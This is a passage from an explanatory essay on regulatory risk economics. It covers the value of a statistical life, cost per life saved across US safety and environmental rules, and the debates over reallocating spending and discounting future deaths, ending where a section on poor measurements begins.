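# Inconsistent risk tolerances and values of a statistical life across regulation, and what they imply for AI

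## What is being compared: the price of reducing risk and the risk left in place

Governments regulate many things that kill people, including cars, polluted air, contaminated water and unsafe buildings. Preventing these deaths costs money, and some danger remains because almost no rule removes a hazard entirely. Both the spending per death prevented and the remaining danger vary enormously between hazards, and economists, lawyers and risk analysts have argued for decades over whether these differences are a mistake. People who want a legal limit on the risk from advanced AI have begun to cite this regulatory record.

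Much of the argument goes wrong because it confuses three similar-sounding quantities: the official value an agency assigns to preventing a death, the cost of its rules per death prevented, and the yearly chance of dying that people still face after the rules take effect. An agency can use the same official value for every rule and still leave people facing very different chances of dying, without making any arithmetic errors.

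### Statistical lives

When a regulator tightens the limit on arsenic in drinking water, a very small risk of death falls for a very large number of people, and nobody can say in advance whose lives will be saved. Multiplying the reduction in risk by the number of people gives the number of statistical lives saved, meaning the expected number of deaths prevented. The US Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives examples. Cutting the yearly risk by 1 in 100,000 for 100,000 people saves one statistical life a year, as does cutting it by 1 in a million for a million people. Cutting it by 1 in 100,000 for 500,000 people saves five.

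The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut:

VSL = willingness to pay / change in risk

People who would each pay $140 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000 have a VSL of $140 / 0.00001, or $14 million. Equivalently, 100,000 such people would together pay $14 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. The size of the group doesn't change the VSL, since doubling it doubles both the money and the deaths prevented.

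The US Departments of Transportation and of Health and Human Services (HHS) now value a statistical life at about $14 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. Economists get such figures mainly from wages in dangerous jobs and from surveys. The Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Mortality Risk Valuation*, updated in January 2026, still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars for all the agency's analyses. But according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), the agency has stopped counting the money value of lives saved when it evaluates air-pollution rules.

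The term "value of a statistical life" has caused trouble from the beginning. Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, traces it to a 1968 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling, who hoped to avoid the moral problem of pricing a life by talking about risks instead of lives. Banzhaf thinks Schelling made the problem more complicated. In its guidance document Circular A-4, the White House budget office tells agencies to make clear that the figure does not apply to an identifiable person or to a very large risk.

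That warning has a mathematical basis as well as a moral one, because the VSL is a rate of exchange for small changes in risk. If someone gives up $140 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, that doesn't show what they would pay to escape a one-in-two chance of death. Applying the same rate would give $7 million, which is more than most people own. EPA once proposed a unit that sounds much less like the price of a person's life, dollars per "micro-risk", where a micro-risk is a one-in-a-million chance of dying. On that scale, a VSL of $14 million becomes $14 per person.

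### What a rule costs per life

Cost per life saved is the net cost of a measure divided by the number of deaths it should prevent. It can be compared with the VSL, which measures what people would pay for the benefit. If the cost per life saved is below the VSL, and preventing deaths is the only benefit, the measure passes a benefit-cost test. A 1993 executive order requires US agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of their largest rules, but, as EPA points out, most environmental statutes do not require a benefit-cost test, and some forbid it.

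Two rules from one agency show how much the stated value and the actual cost can differ. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Transportation Department agency that sets car safety standards, has ordered manufacturers to fit both automatic emergency braking and rear-view cameras.

The braking rule is NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The agency expects it to cost about $354 million a year and to prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries. That is just under $1 million per life if only deaths are counted. Counting injuries as fractions of a death, NHTSA puts the cost at $550,000 to $680,000 per "equivalent life", compared with a departmental VSL of $11.6 million. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. The department is preparing a proposal to give them two more years, according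 to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a review by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

In its camera rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), NHTSA estimated a cost of $15.9 million to $26.3 million per equivalent life saved, when the department's VSL was about $9 million. The agency expected the rule to cost at least $546 million a year and bring at most $396 million in monetized benefits. It went ahead because Congress had ordered a rule in 2007, after a campaign over children killed by reversing cars. NHTSA also argued that money could not capture everything at stake, since the victims are often small children and the driver is often a parent. It had considered parking sensors too, but they did so little to make drivers stop that they would have cost $44.6 million to $94.1 million per equivalent life saved.

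So the cameras cost roughly thirty to forty times as much per life saved as the brakes, within one department and under one method of valuing life. Only the cameras fail the benefit-cost test. The brakes cost far less per life saved than the VSL of $11.6 million, and a regulator need not spend that much when less will do. Where the law allows its use, the VSL is a ceiling on spending per life saved. The brakes' average cost does not show whether a stricter braking rule would have saved more lives and still stayed under that ceiling.

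The range around each of these figures comes from discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits the later they occur. At a yearly rate *r*, a benefit *t* years away counts 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* as much as the same benefit today. A manufacturer pays for a camera when it builds the car, but the camera prevents deaths over all the years the car stays on the road, so a higher rate lowers the discounted benefit but not the cost.

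Circular A-4 asks agencies to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%, and the choice matters a great deal over long periods. A death prevented 40 years from now counts as about 0.31 of a death today at 3%, and as about 0.07 at 7%. A measure that costs $10 million now and prevents one death 40 years from now therefore costs about $33 million per discounted life at 3% and $150 million at 7%. Discounting also reduces the number of life years counted. Kearsley puts the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old American at 40.7 years, which falls to 23.1 years when discounted at 3% and to 13.7 at 7%.

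### The risk that remains

Accepted risk is the probability of death that a rule leaves in place. The term "accepted" is loose, because often nobody chose the figure or even calculated it. NHTSA did not justify either car rule by a tolerable yearly risk, but the yearly risk that each rule leaves in place can be calculated from the agency's numbers.

NHTSA counted about 8,070 deaths in 2019 from rear-end crashes involving light vehicles and crashes involving pedestrians. The braking rule should prevent 362 of these deaths a year, leaving about 7,700, or an annual risk of roughly 1 in 43,000 across about 330 million Americans. Reversing cars and light trucks were killing 210 people a year when NHTSA wrote the camera rule. Once every vehicle has a camera, which the agency expects by about 2054, that number should fall by 58 to 69, mostly because of cameras that manufacturers were going to install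 anyway. The remaining risk is a little under 1 in 2 million a year. The agency imposed a far higher cost per life saved for reversing deaths, although they were by far the smaller hazard both before and after the rule.

These are crude averages, and somebody who walks along unlit roads every night faces a much higher risk than 1 in 43,000. Analysts can average over the whole country, over pedestrians or over the people most exposed, and their choice can change the answer by a factor of ten even though the number of deaths is the same. In a report on acceptable risk for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues concluded more broadly that many such decisions depend on how somebody has defined the problem, including which options and consequences they consider.

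### One price, two tolerances

Even a very careful government generally cannot both pay the same for every life it saves and leave everyone facing the same risk.

Two hypothetical hazards, A and B, each expose one million people to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, so each causes 100 expected deaths a year. A regulator can cut either risk to 1 in 100,000, and then to 1 in a million. The only difference is that each reduction costs ten times as much for A as for B.

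| Hazard | Cut in yearly risk | Deaths prevented a year | Cost a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 90 | $90 million | $1 million |
| A | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 9 | $900 million | $100 million |
| B | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 90 | $9 million | $100,000 |
| B | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 9 | $90 million | $10 million |

A regulator with a VSL of $14 million requires every risk reduction that costs less than that per life saved. For A, this means stopping at 1 in 100,000, because going further would cost $100 million per life. For B, it means continuing to 1 in a million. Ten people a year still die from A and one from B. Anyone who looked only at the remaining risks would conclude that the regulator was ten times as lax about A, although it applied the same price per life to both.

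Now suppose the regulator insists on equal risks. If it holds both hazards to 1 in a million, it pays $100 million per life for the last nine lives it saves from A and $10 million per life for the last nine from B. If it lets both stay at 1 in 100,000, it does not save nine lives from B that it could have saved for $10 million each, a price within its own VSL. Risks and prices per life can both be equal only if safety costs about the same for both hazards, and there is no reason to expect that of drinking water and airliners.

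Unequal risks are therefore not evidence of unequal prices, and someone who complains of inconsistency has to say whether they want equal prices or equal risks. Equal prices aren't necessarily better than equal risks, since the people exposed to A might reasonably object to living with ten times the danger just because it is expensive to reduce.

A rule's average cost per life can fall below the VSL even when its last step costs far more. Suppose a single rule takes A in the table from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The rule costs $990 million and prevents 99 deaths, an average of $10 million per life, so it passes at a VSL of $14 million. But $900 million of that goes to preventing the last nine deaths, or $100 million each. To apply one price consistently, a regulator has to compare the VSL with the cost per life of the last step it takes. Published costs per life are usually averages over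 a whole rule, and two rules with very different averages may have stopped at the same marginal cost per life.

Structural engineers write this kind of reasoning openly into their codes. *Target Reliability*, part of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, lists target yearly probabilities of failure. For offices and apartment buildings, the target is about 1 in 2,000 where extra safety is expensive, 1 in 100,000 where its cost is normal, and 1 in 200,000 where it is cheap. The target therefore varies a hundredfold within one class of consequences. These are probabilities that the structure fails, and an occupant's chance of dying is lower. Finished buildings usually get a laxer target than new designs because strengthening them costs more.

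JCSS (2025) still taught the same targets in a course on the code, while conceding that real structures are difficult to sort into the classes. The targets come from minimizing total monetary cost. In *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design*, the engineers whose framework underlies the 2015 edition of the international standard ISO 2394 point out that this method does not guarantee an acceptable level of safety for the people inside. They therefore add a minimum reliability, which they derive from the marginal cost of saving a life rather than from a fixed level of risk.

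Health and safety regulation as a whole holds neither the price nor the risk constant, as the brakes and the cameras show. There are three main views of this inconsistency. Some argue that it wastes lives, because moving money from expensive measures to cheap ones would prevent more deaths at no extra cost. Critics reply that it is largely an artefact of how analysts made the figures, including the measures they selected, the discount rates they applied and the benefits they left out. Others accept that the differences are real but argue that there are good reasons to treat hazards differently, such as whether people chose the risk, who bears it and how they would die.

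## The view that inconsistent spending costs lives

Suppose a government runs two programmes, one that costs $100 million for each life it saves and one that costs $1 million. If it moves $100 million from the first programme to the second, it saves a hundred lives instead of one without spending more. People who think inconsistent spending leads to avoidable deaths believe that governments constantly pass up trades like this. In their view, the 99 extra deaths from leaving the money where it is matter as much as any others, even though nobody will ever know who would have been saved.

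Most people who make this argument don't present it as a case for less safety. John Graham describes the goal as more protection at less overall cost in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (2008). Graham is a risk analyst who, in the early 2000s, ran OIRA, the White House office that reviews agencies' major rules. Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, all prominent economists, also thought that moving money between environmental, health and safety regulations could save significant numbers of lives with fewer resources.

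### Why the last life saved should cost the same everywhere

The argument concerns marginal cost, meaning the cost of saving one more life. Suppose a government divides a fixed budget among several programmes, and each extra dollar in a programme saves a little less than the dollar before it. Programme 1 has a marginal cost per life of *c*₁ and programme 2 has a marginal cost of *c*₂. If the government moves a small sum *d* from programme 1 to programme 2, then

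change in lives saved = *d*/*c*₂ − *d*/*c*₁

This is positive whenever *c*₁ is larger than *c*₂, so some transfer between two programmes saves lives as long as their marginal costs differ. Each transfer narrows the gap, because programme 2 uses up its cheapest opportunities while programme 1 gives up its most expensive ones, and the gains stop when *c*₁ = *c*₂. A budget therefore saves the most lives when the last life saved costs the same in every funded programme. A programme whose first life saved would cost more than this should get nothing.

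The two hypothetical hazards described earlier, A and B, show how much shifting spending can achieve. Each would kill 100 people a year if the government did nothing. Suppose the government has cut the risk from A to 1 in a million, at great expense, and has ignored B. It then lets the risk from A rise to 1 in 100,000 and uses some of the savings to cut the risk from B to 1 in a million.

| | Yearly cost, A | Deaths from A | Yearly cost, B | Deaths from B | Total cost | Total deaths |
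|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $990 million | 1 | $0 | 100 | $990 million | 101 |
| After | $90 million | 10 | $99 million | 1 | $189 million | 11 |

Ninety fewer people die each year, and the government has $801 million left over. But nine more people die from A, and they might never have been exposed to B. Supporters of reallocation accept this because they count every death equally.

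Real measures come in discrete steps, so marginal costs rarely match exactly. In practice, an analyst ranks measures by cost per life saved and funds them from the cheapest upwards until the money runs out. Shifting spending between regulations doesn't require moving money between agencies, because companies and their customers pay most of the costs. The government can loosen one rule and tighten another while keeping the total cost the same.

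None of this requires putting a price on life. An official who refuses to say what a life is worth can still agree that saving a hundred lives is better than saving one for the same money. The government needs a VSL only to decide how large the total budget should be.

Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, derives the same rule from the choices of one person, and gets a price as well. The person can buy safety by taking a safer job at lower pay or by spending money on their health. Let π be their chance of survival, *u* the value to them of being alive with their money, and *v* the value to them of leaving that money to their heirs. An extra dollar is worth *u*′ to them if they live and *v*′ if they die. They do best if they keep buying safety, from either source, until its price per unit of survival reaches

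VSL = (*u* − *v*) / (π*u*′ + (1 − π)*v*′)

The numerator is what the person loses by dying, and the denominator is what one more dollar is worth to them on average. Neither depends on where the safety comes from, so the person should pay the same rate for a safer job, a safer car or a healthier diet. Viscusi concludes that if a regulation departs far from this rate, the government could probably do better.

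The derivation assumes that people know the risks they face and can buy safety in small amounts. It equalizes the price of safety across one person's choices, but the price can differ between people. It also includes only one kind of death, so it doesn't refute the view that dying of cancer is worse than dying in a car crash.

### The first comparisons

Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, reviewed 35 studies of the costs and benefits of health, safety and environmental programmes. Some studies considered several options, so the review covered 57 policy comparisons, usually between the status quo and something safer. For each comparison, they calculated the net cost per extra life saved, without trying to correct for costs or benefits that the original analysts had missed.

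In 13 of the 57 comparisons, the safer option saved at least as much money as it cost, even without counting the lives saved. The median cost per life saved was $64,000 for policies that concerned NHTSA, the car safety agency, $2.6 million for EPA, and $12.1 million for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety agency. Counting years of life instead of lives widened these gaps, because people who die in car crashes lose about 41 years on average, compared with about 16 for people who die of cancer.

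Graham and Vaupel also checked whether the value placed on a life made much difference, using a wide range of values plausible at the time, from $170,000 to $3 million. Only 11 of the 57 comparisons had a cost per life within that range. The other 46 fell below or above it, so the choice of value within the range didn't change the conclusion. This is good evidence that an analyst can often identify a bargain without first deciding what a life is worth.

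Their figures for acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, show how quickly marginal costs can rise. Limiting it to 2 parts per million in workplaces would cost $3.5 million per life saved. Tightening the limit from 2 parts to 1 would cost $28.8 million per additional life saved, and from 1 part to 0.2, $169 million. So a regulator could give up the most expensive protection against acrylonitrile and keep most of the rest.

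Graham and Vaupel called their comparison crude, and most of the policies in it were ones that agencies were considering but had not necessarily adopted. They accepted that a government might reasonably spend more to prevent painful deaths, or deaths from risks that people hadn't chosen. But they asked how much more, and doubted that these reasons could explain such large differences.

### Morrall's 44 rules

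In *A Review of the Record* (1986), John Morrall, an economist at OIRA, found 44 federal rules with reasonably complete data. Agencies had issued 26 of them, proposed 10 and rejected 8. He started from the agencies' own estimates at the time of each decision. He then subtracted monetary benefits from the costs and converted injuries into deaths, counting 50 hospitalizations or two permanent disabilities as one death.

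Morrall then discounted both costs and benefits at 10% a year, which affects the results a great deal. At that rate, preventing a death 20 years from now counts about 15% as much as preventing one today. This makes rules against slow-developing cancers look expensive, and critics have attacked him for it. He defended discounting lives by arguing that a regulator who discounts only costs would prefer saving 100 people in ten years to saving 99 now.

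He also thought agencies exaggerated what their rules would achieve. In 12 cases he replaced an agency's risk estimate with one from a published study, and he often cut the assumed effectiveness of safety rules, for example from 100% to 50%. He generally kept the agencies' cost estimates.

Some rows from his table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations per Life Saved*, illustrate the spread in costs. The initial risk is an exposed person's yearly chance of death before the rule.

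| Rule | Status in 1986 | Initial yearly risk | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering columns (1967) | Issued | 7.7 in 100,000 | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Airbags or automatic seat belts (1984) | Issued | 9.1 in 100,000 | 1,850 | $300,000 |
| Emergency floor lighting in aircraft (1984) | Issued | 2.2 in 100 million | 5 | $700,000 |
| Asbestos in workplaces (1972) | Issued | 3.9 in 10,000 | 396 | $7.4 million |
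| Arsenic in workplaces (1978) | Issued | 1.8 in 1,000 | 11.7 | $92.5 million |
| The hormone DES in cattle feed (1979) | Issued | 3.1 in 10 million | 68 | $132 million |
| Formaldehyde in workplaces (1985) | Proposed | 6.8 in 10 million | 0.01 | $72 billion |

The initial risks addressed by the 44 rules span five orders of magnitude, and the size of the risk is a poor guide to the cost per life saved. The rule on aircraft floor lighting addressed a tiny risk but cost little per life saved. The arsenic rule addressed a risk about 80,000 times as large for the people exposed, and it cost more than a hundred times as much per life saved. A regulator who set priorities by the size of the risk alone would have put the arsenic rule ahead of the floor lighting rule.

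The costs range from $100,000 to $72 billion per life saved. The top figure is for a rule that OSHA had only proposed, which would have saved one life a century. Among the rules that agencies had issued, costs ranged from $100,000 to $132 million, still a factor of more than a thousand.

Morrall estimated that the issued rules saved 5,381 lives a year. Four vehicle design rules, covering steering columns, airbags or automatic belts, fuel systems, and side doors, accounted for 4,030 of these, or 75%. Ten issued rules cost $19 million or more for each life saved, and together they saved only about 200 lives a year. Morrall thought rules that expensive very likely wasted resources.

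Morrall found that the cost per life saved differed most between safety rules, which target accidents, and cancer rules. The median was $500,000 for issued and proposed safety rules and $37.6 million for cancer rules. At those costs, $1 billion would save 2,000 people through safety rules or 27 through cancer rules. He therefore recommended considering more safety regulation as well as less cancer regulation.

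The figure of 2,000 lives assumes that the government could find more safety measures as good as those in Morrall's table. Morrall stated this assumption, but it is a big one, because once every new car has a collapsible steering column, buying more columns saves no more lives. His costs were also mostly averages, which can hide large differences. In his example, OSHA expected a rule on grain dust explosions to save lives mostly at large export elevators, but most of the costs fell on small country elevators.

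### How Tengs and Graham got 60,200 lives

To estimate what a reallocation could achieve, an analyst needs to know which cheap measures people are not already using. Tammy Tengs, a graduate student under Graham at Harvard, tried to find out. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), she and her colleagues collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States and revised them where they could so that the definitions matched. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

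In a 1996 book chapter, *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, Tengs and Graham used this list to estimate the number of lives lost. Tengs describes the calculation in *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report for the think tank NCPA, and Heinzerling describes it in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002).

They first kept only the 185 measures with national figures for yearly cost and effect. For each one, they asked experts what share of the target population was receiving it as of 1992. If 80% of black newborns were screened for sickle cell disease, for instance, the country was paying 80% of the cost of a full programme and getting 80% of the benefit. Adding up all 185 measures, they estimated that the country was spending $21.4 billion a year and gaining 592,000 years of life.

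Then they reallocated the same $21.4 billion on paper, funding the most cost-effective measures first. This would have saved 1,230,000 years of life, about 638,000 more than the original allocation. When they maximized lives instead of years of life, the same method would have saved an additional 60,200 lives a year.

They also calculated that the country could save the same number of lives for $31.1 billion a year less. That is more than the $21.4 billion it was spending, which is possible only because some of the measures save more money than they cost. When doctors advise pregnant women to stop smoking, for example, the savings on medical care exceed the cost of the doctors' time.

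Sickle cell screening and treatment for newborns cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. Tengs proposed moving $45,000 a year from the emission controls to newborns who weren't getting screened. The newborns would gain 192 years of life in total, while people in or near the phosphorus plants would lose about three days at the stated cost.

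Tengs tested other ways of setting priorities on a set of ten measures, holding spending at about $210 million. The existing pattern saved 7,645 years of life. Funding the cheapest programmes first saved 8,367, funding the most effective ones first saved 8,357, and funding those that reached the most people first saved 8,999. Funding those with the lowest cost per year of life gained first saved 9,325. This last result is unsurprising, since the aim was to save the most years of life for a given sum. It is more surprising that the other three rules also did better than the existing pattern.

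The full reallocation funded everything costing up to about $600,000 per year of life saved. Tengs thought this was probably too much, because people's own choices about risk suggested a value of a few hundred thousand dollars. With a limit of $100,000, the country would have spent less than it did and still saved more years of life.

Most of the calculation behind the 60,200 lives isn't about regulation, though people often quote the figure as a verdict on regulation. Heinzerling, a law professor and a leading critic of this research, cites Tengs's doctoral thesis, in which medicine provided over half of the potential gain and toxin control only about 5%. Reallocating resources within EPA could provide less than 2% of the gain. A separate calculation for 139 government regulations, however, found that the same $4.11 billion a year could save 211,000 years of life instead of 94,000. Heinzerling's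 main objection is that many of the environmental measures were never in force, so there was no spending on them to reallocate.

The evidence also conflicts on whether governments ignore cost-effectiveness. Tengs found no relationship between how cost-effective a measure was and how widely people used it, either among the 185 measures or among the regulations. But Morrall had found that the rules agencies rejected had a median cost of $289 million per life saved, compared with $2 million for the rules they issued. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a study for ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, reports that other researchers found a similar pattern for environmental carcinogens, which agencies tended to regulate vigorously when the cost was below about $2 million per life saved, but not when it was much higher. So agencies seem to have rejected many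 of the least cost-effective rules, even though they issued some that cost a great deal per life saved.

### "Statistical murder"

The calculation became famous partly because of the phrase "statistical murder". In Harvard Magazine's *Life, Death, & the Dice* (1996), Graham warned that by focusing on what is scary instead of what kills people, "we may end up committing a form of statistical murder". Joanne Linnerooth had used the image earlier in a 1982 essay, *Murdering Statistical Lives...?*, which Graham later cited on the public's preference for saving people it can identify. Heinzerling reports that Graham applied his phrase to the roughly 60,000 lives a year, and in that form it entered the fight over regulatory reform. The project was already well publicized. Tengs recalls that after the Wall Street Journal wrote about it in 1994, about twenty other newspapers followed, and she received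 some 1,500 requests for the papers.

The deaths Tengs and Graham calculated are better described as part of the opportunity cost of spending decisions than as "murder." A murderer intends somebody's death, while these deaths would result from separate decisions by agencies, doctors, companies and patients who share no budget.

### Sweden and the later tables

The cost of saving a life also varies widely in Sweden. Ramsberg and Sjöberg (1997), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Lifesaving Interventions in Sweden*, compiled a table of 165 measures. Several saved money, and the most expensive cost several hundred million kronor or more per life saved. Costs varied greatly both within and between sectors, as in American tables. The measures were not a representative sample, and some of the data were of uncertain quality. Even so, the table makes it harder to blame the whole pattern on American law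 or agencies.

Each figure in such a table comes from a single decision, which gives only an upper or lower limit on how much a government values a life. Adopting a measure that costs $70,000 per life saved shows that the government values a life at $70,000 or more, and rejecting one that costs $132 million shows only that it values a life at less than that. Adopting an expensive measure while leaving a cheap one undone is what counts against a government.

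Morrall (2003), in *Saving Lives*, extended the earlier ranking to 76 federal rules issued between 1967 and 2001. He again found wide differences in cost per life saved, with rules against accidents and cardiovascular risks costing less than rules against cancer. This time he also suggested several new rules that he expected to save lives more cheaply than the vast majority of those already issued, which is some evidence that the money could have been better spent elsewhere. He replied to his critics, arguing that most of their specific complaints rested on misrepresentations and mistakes.

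The White House budget office (OMB) published its own table of 50 rules in 1992. About a decade later, its *Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health* ranked ten rules from 1995 to 2000. Padding car interiors against head injuries cost about $50,000 per year of life saved, and limiting the solvent methylene chloride in workplaces cost $1.16 million. But one EPA rule on by-products of water disinfection could have come anywhere in the ranking. It was estimated to save between zero and 5,130 years of life a year, so its cost per year of life ranged from less than zero to infinity. OMB also warned that agencies find it difficult to reverse a rule once they have issued it, and may be unable to adopt "more" of a rule that ranks well. It thought these tables were most useful for rules that agencies are still considering.

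Nobody appears to have published a table of similar scope between 2015 and 2026. Costs per life can still differ widely, as they do between the rear-view camera and automatic braking rules, but two rules aren't enough to estimate how many lives a government could save today by reallocating its spending, and the figure of 60,200 is for the United States in 1992.

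## The view that the cost-per-life tables mislead

The critics of these tables, most of them law professors, think that analysts themselves produced much of the spread in costs. If they are right, moving money from the most expensive entries to the least expensive would save far fewer lives than Graham and Morrall expected. Some of the criticisms are easy to check, but the one that changes the numbers most is about discounting, and people who agree on the arithmetic still disagree about whether to discount.

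### Rules that never took effect

In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), Heinzerling traced the entries in Morrall's table back to the original rules. Donohue's *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (1999) summarizes her results but rejects much of her argument. Morrall had judged 22 of his 44 rules too expensive because each cost more than $26.8 million per life saved, in 1998 dollars. Heinzerling pointed out that agencies had withdrawn or never adopted several of the worst ones because they cost too much. She also showed that Morrall's estimates of costs and benefits were consistently less favourable than the agencies' own. After these corrections, 11 rules still looked too expensive, and only two did once she also stopped discounting future deaths.

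Heinzerling is clearly right about the rejected rules. By Morrall's own figures, agencies had issued only about ten of the 22. The economists George Van Houtven and Maureen Cropper found that, other things being equal, EPA was less likely to select a standard if it cost more, according to *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save* in *Resources*. A table that mixes rejected options with real rules therefore makes the government look more wasteful than it was.

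The dispute over risk estimates is harder to judge, because an agency has some reason to be optimistic about a rule it wants to issue, while an economist in the office that reviews the rule has some reason to be sceptical. Morrall disputed most of the specific criticisms. His later ranking avoids the problem of rejected rules by covering only rules that agencies issued, and the costs per life saved still vary widely.

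Measures that never took effect are a bigger problem in Tengs and Graham's calculation of 60,200 lives. Of its 185 measures, 90 were environmental controls that would be EPA's responsibility, and Heinzerling found that only 11 of these had ever taken effect. The other 79 included bans on 31 asbestos products. EPA never banned ten of these products, and a court overturned its bans on the rest. In the longer list of 587 measures, the most expensive was controlling chloroform from paper mills, at $99 billion per year of life saved. EPA never proposed it, but Graham described it as an EPA standard that was imposing this cost.

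A reallocation needs something new to fund, so it can include unused measures, but it is a mistake to take money away from them. Tengs told the Senate that she and Graham had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures. Even if all 20 were among the 79 environmental measures that never took effect, they must have counted the other 59 as at least partly in use.

Tengs (2002) answered the criticisms in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*. On the 59 measures, she said experts had told her and Graham that some companies adopted such controls voluntarily. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, called this assumption questionable. A company that cleans up its emissions pays the whole cost, while its neighbours get most of the benefit, so few companies would spend millions of dollars per life saved unless the law required it. Heinzerling had also asked Tengs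 and Graham what implementation rates they had assumed for the 79 measures, but neither told her.

The effect on the figure of 60,200 lives is probably limited, however. The 139 government regulations in Tengs and Graham's separate calculation cost $4.11 billion a year, out of $21.4 billion for all 185 measures. If the 139 include all the environmental controls, as seems likely, spending that never happened made up less than a fifth of the total. Removing it would shrink the reallocated budget, and the least cost-effective purchases would be cut first. The calculation for regulations alone is much less reliable, because at least 59 of the 139 were measures that no agency had required.

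Tengs herself rejected the popular reading of the 60,200 lives as a judgment of regulation, telling the Senate, "We did not conduct an analysis of the output of the regulatory system." But Graham had cited the figure to a Senate committee in 1999 as evidence that a smarter regulatory system could protect people better at lower cost.

### What discounting does to the figures

Suppose a rule costs $5 million for each death it prevents, and the money is spent today. If the death would have happened *t* years from now, and the analyst discounts at a yearly rate *r*, then

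discounted cost per life = $5 million × (1 + *r*)^*t*

| Years until the death | No discounting | 3% | 7% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| 10 | $5 million | $7 million | $10 million | $13 million |
| 20 | $5 million | $9 million | $19 million | $34 million |
| 30 | $5 million | $12 million | $38 million | $87 million |
| 40 | $5 million | $16 million | $75 million | $226 million |

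Suppose a rule costs $5 million today for each death it prevents 30 years from now. At Morrall's discount rate of 10%, each of those deaths counts as about 5.7% of a death today, so the rule appears to cost $87 million per life. At 3%, each counts as about 41%, and the rule appears to cost $12 million per life. A high discount rate therefore makes rules against slow-developing cancers look worse than safety rules, even if both prevent the same number of deaths for the same money.

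This could account for much of the difference that Morrall found. His median cancer rule cost 75 times as much per life saved as his median safety rule. If every cancer death were 30 years away and every accidental death immediate, the gap would shrink to about tenfold at a 3% discount rate and about fourfold with no discounting. With a 40-year lag and no discounting, it would fall below twofold. Real lags vary by substance, so these figures are rough, but they show that the 75-fold gap should be quoted together with its discount rate.

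Few of Morrall's defenders need to insist on a 10% discount rate, since the White House was already recommending 7% in 1992 (Sunstein and Rowell 2007). Whether to discount deaths at all is a harder question. Heinzerling argues against it because money in a bank earns interest and lives don't. Someone who dies of cancer in 30 years, she says, loses a whole life, not the quarter of one that remains after discounting at 5%. She adds that a company usually cuts people's exposure to a pollutant at about the time it spends the money, so the costs and benefits come at about the same time and there is nothing to discount.

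That last argument depends on whether one counts the benefit as the reduction in exposure, which happens now, or the death it prevents, which is decades away. EPA (2016) tells analysts to allow for this delay and to discount future reductions in risk at the same rate as costs. Most people would presumably pay less to avoid a risk of dying in 30 years than to avoid the same risk today, because they would have fewer years left to lose by then.

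Tengs defended discounting with the Keeler-Cretin paradox, which arises when an analyst discounts money but not lives. Suppose it costs $1 million to save a life, now or later, and money earns 5% a year. A government that invests $1 million for 15 years will have about $2.1 million and can save two people instead of one. After another 15 years it can save four. Waiting always looks better, so the government never saves anyone. OMB also gives this reason for discounting costs and health effects at the same rate.

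Heinzerling calls the paradox fantastical. She argues that the cost of saving a life may rise, and that a government that lets people breathe a carcinogen today can't go back and protect them in 2050. She also knows of no one who would keep the money in the bank forever. These are good replies to the literal story about waiting, but they don't answer the better argument for discounting, which is that people needn't pay as much today to avoid a distant risk as an immediate one.

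Both sides' answers are hard to accept over very long periods. Heinzerling points out that at a 5% discount rate, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today. Viscusi (2007) gives weights of 0.23 after 50 years and 0.05 after 100, which correspond to a rate of about 3%, and argues that such numbers follow from treating all effects of a policy consistently and need not cause alarm. But the cancer rules in the tables involve delays of decades, and for those delays Donohue's position seems the most reasonable. He considers 10% too high and zero too low, and thinks analysts should show results at several rates in between.

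Tengs also argued that discounting hardly affects her results because toxin controls save so few people. Heinzerling replied that discounting can raise a toxin control's cost per life saved by several orders of magnitude. Both can be right, because discounting can make one control look a thousand times as expensive while barely changing the national total of lives saved.

### Poor measurements and missing benefits

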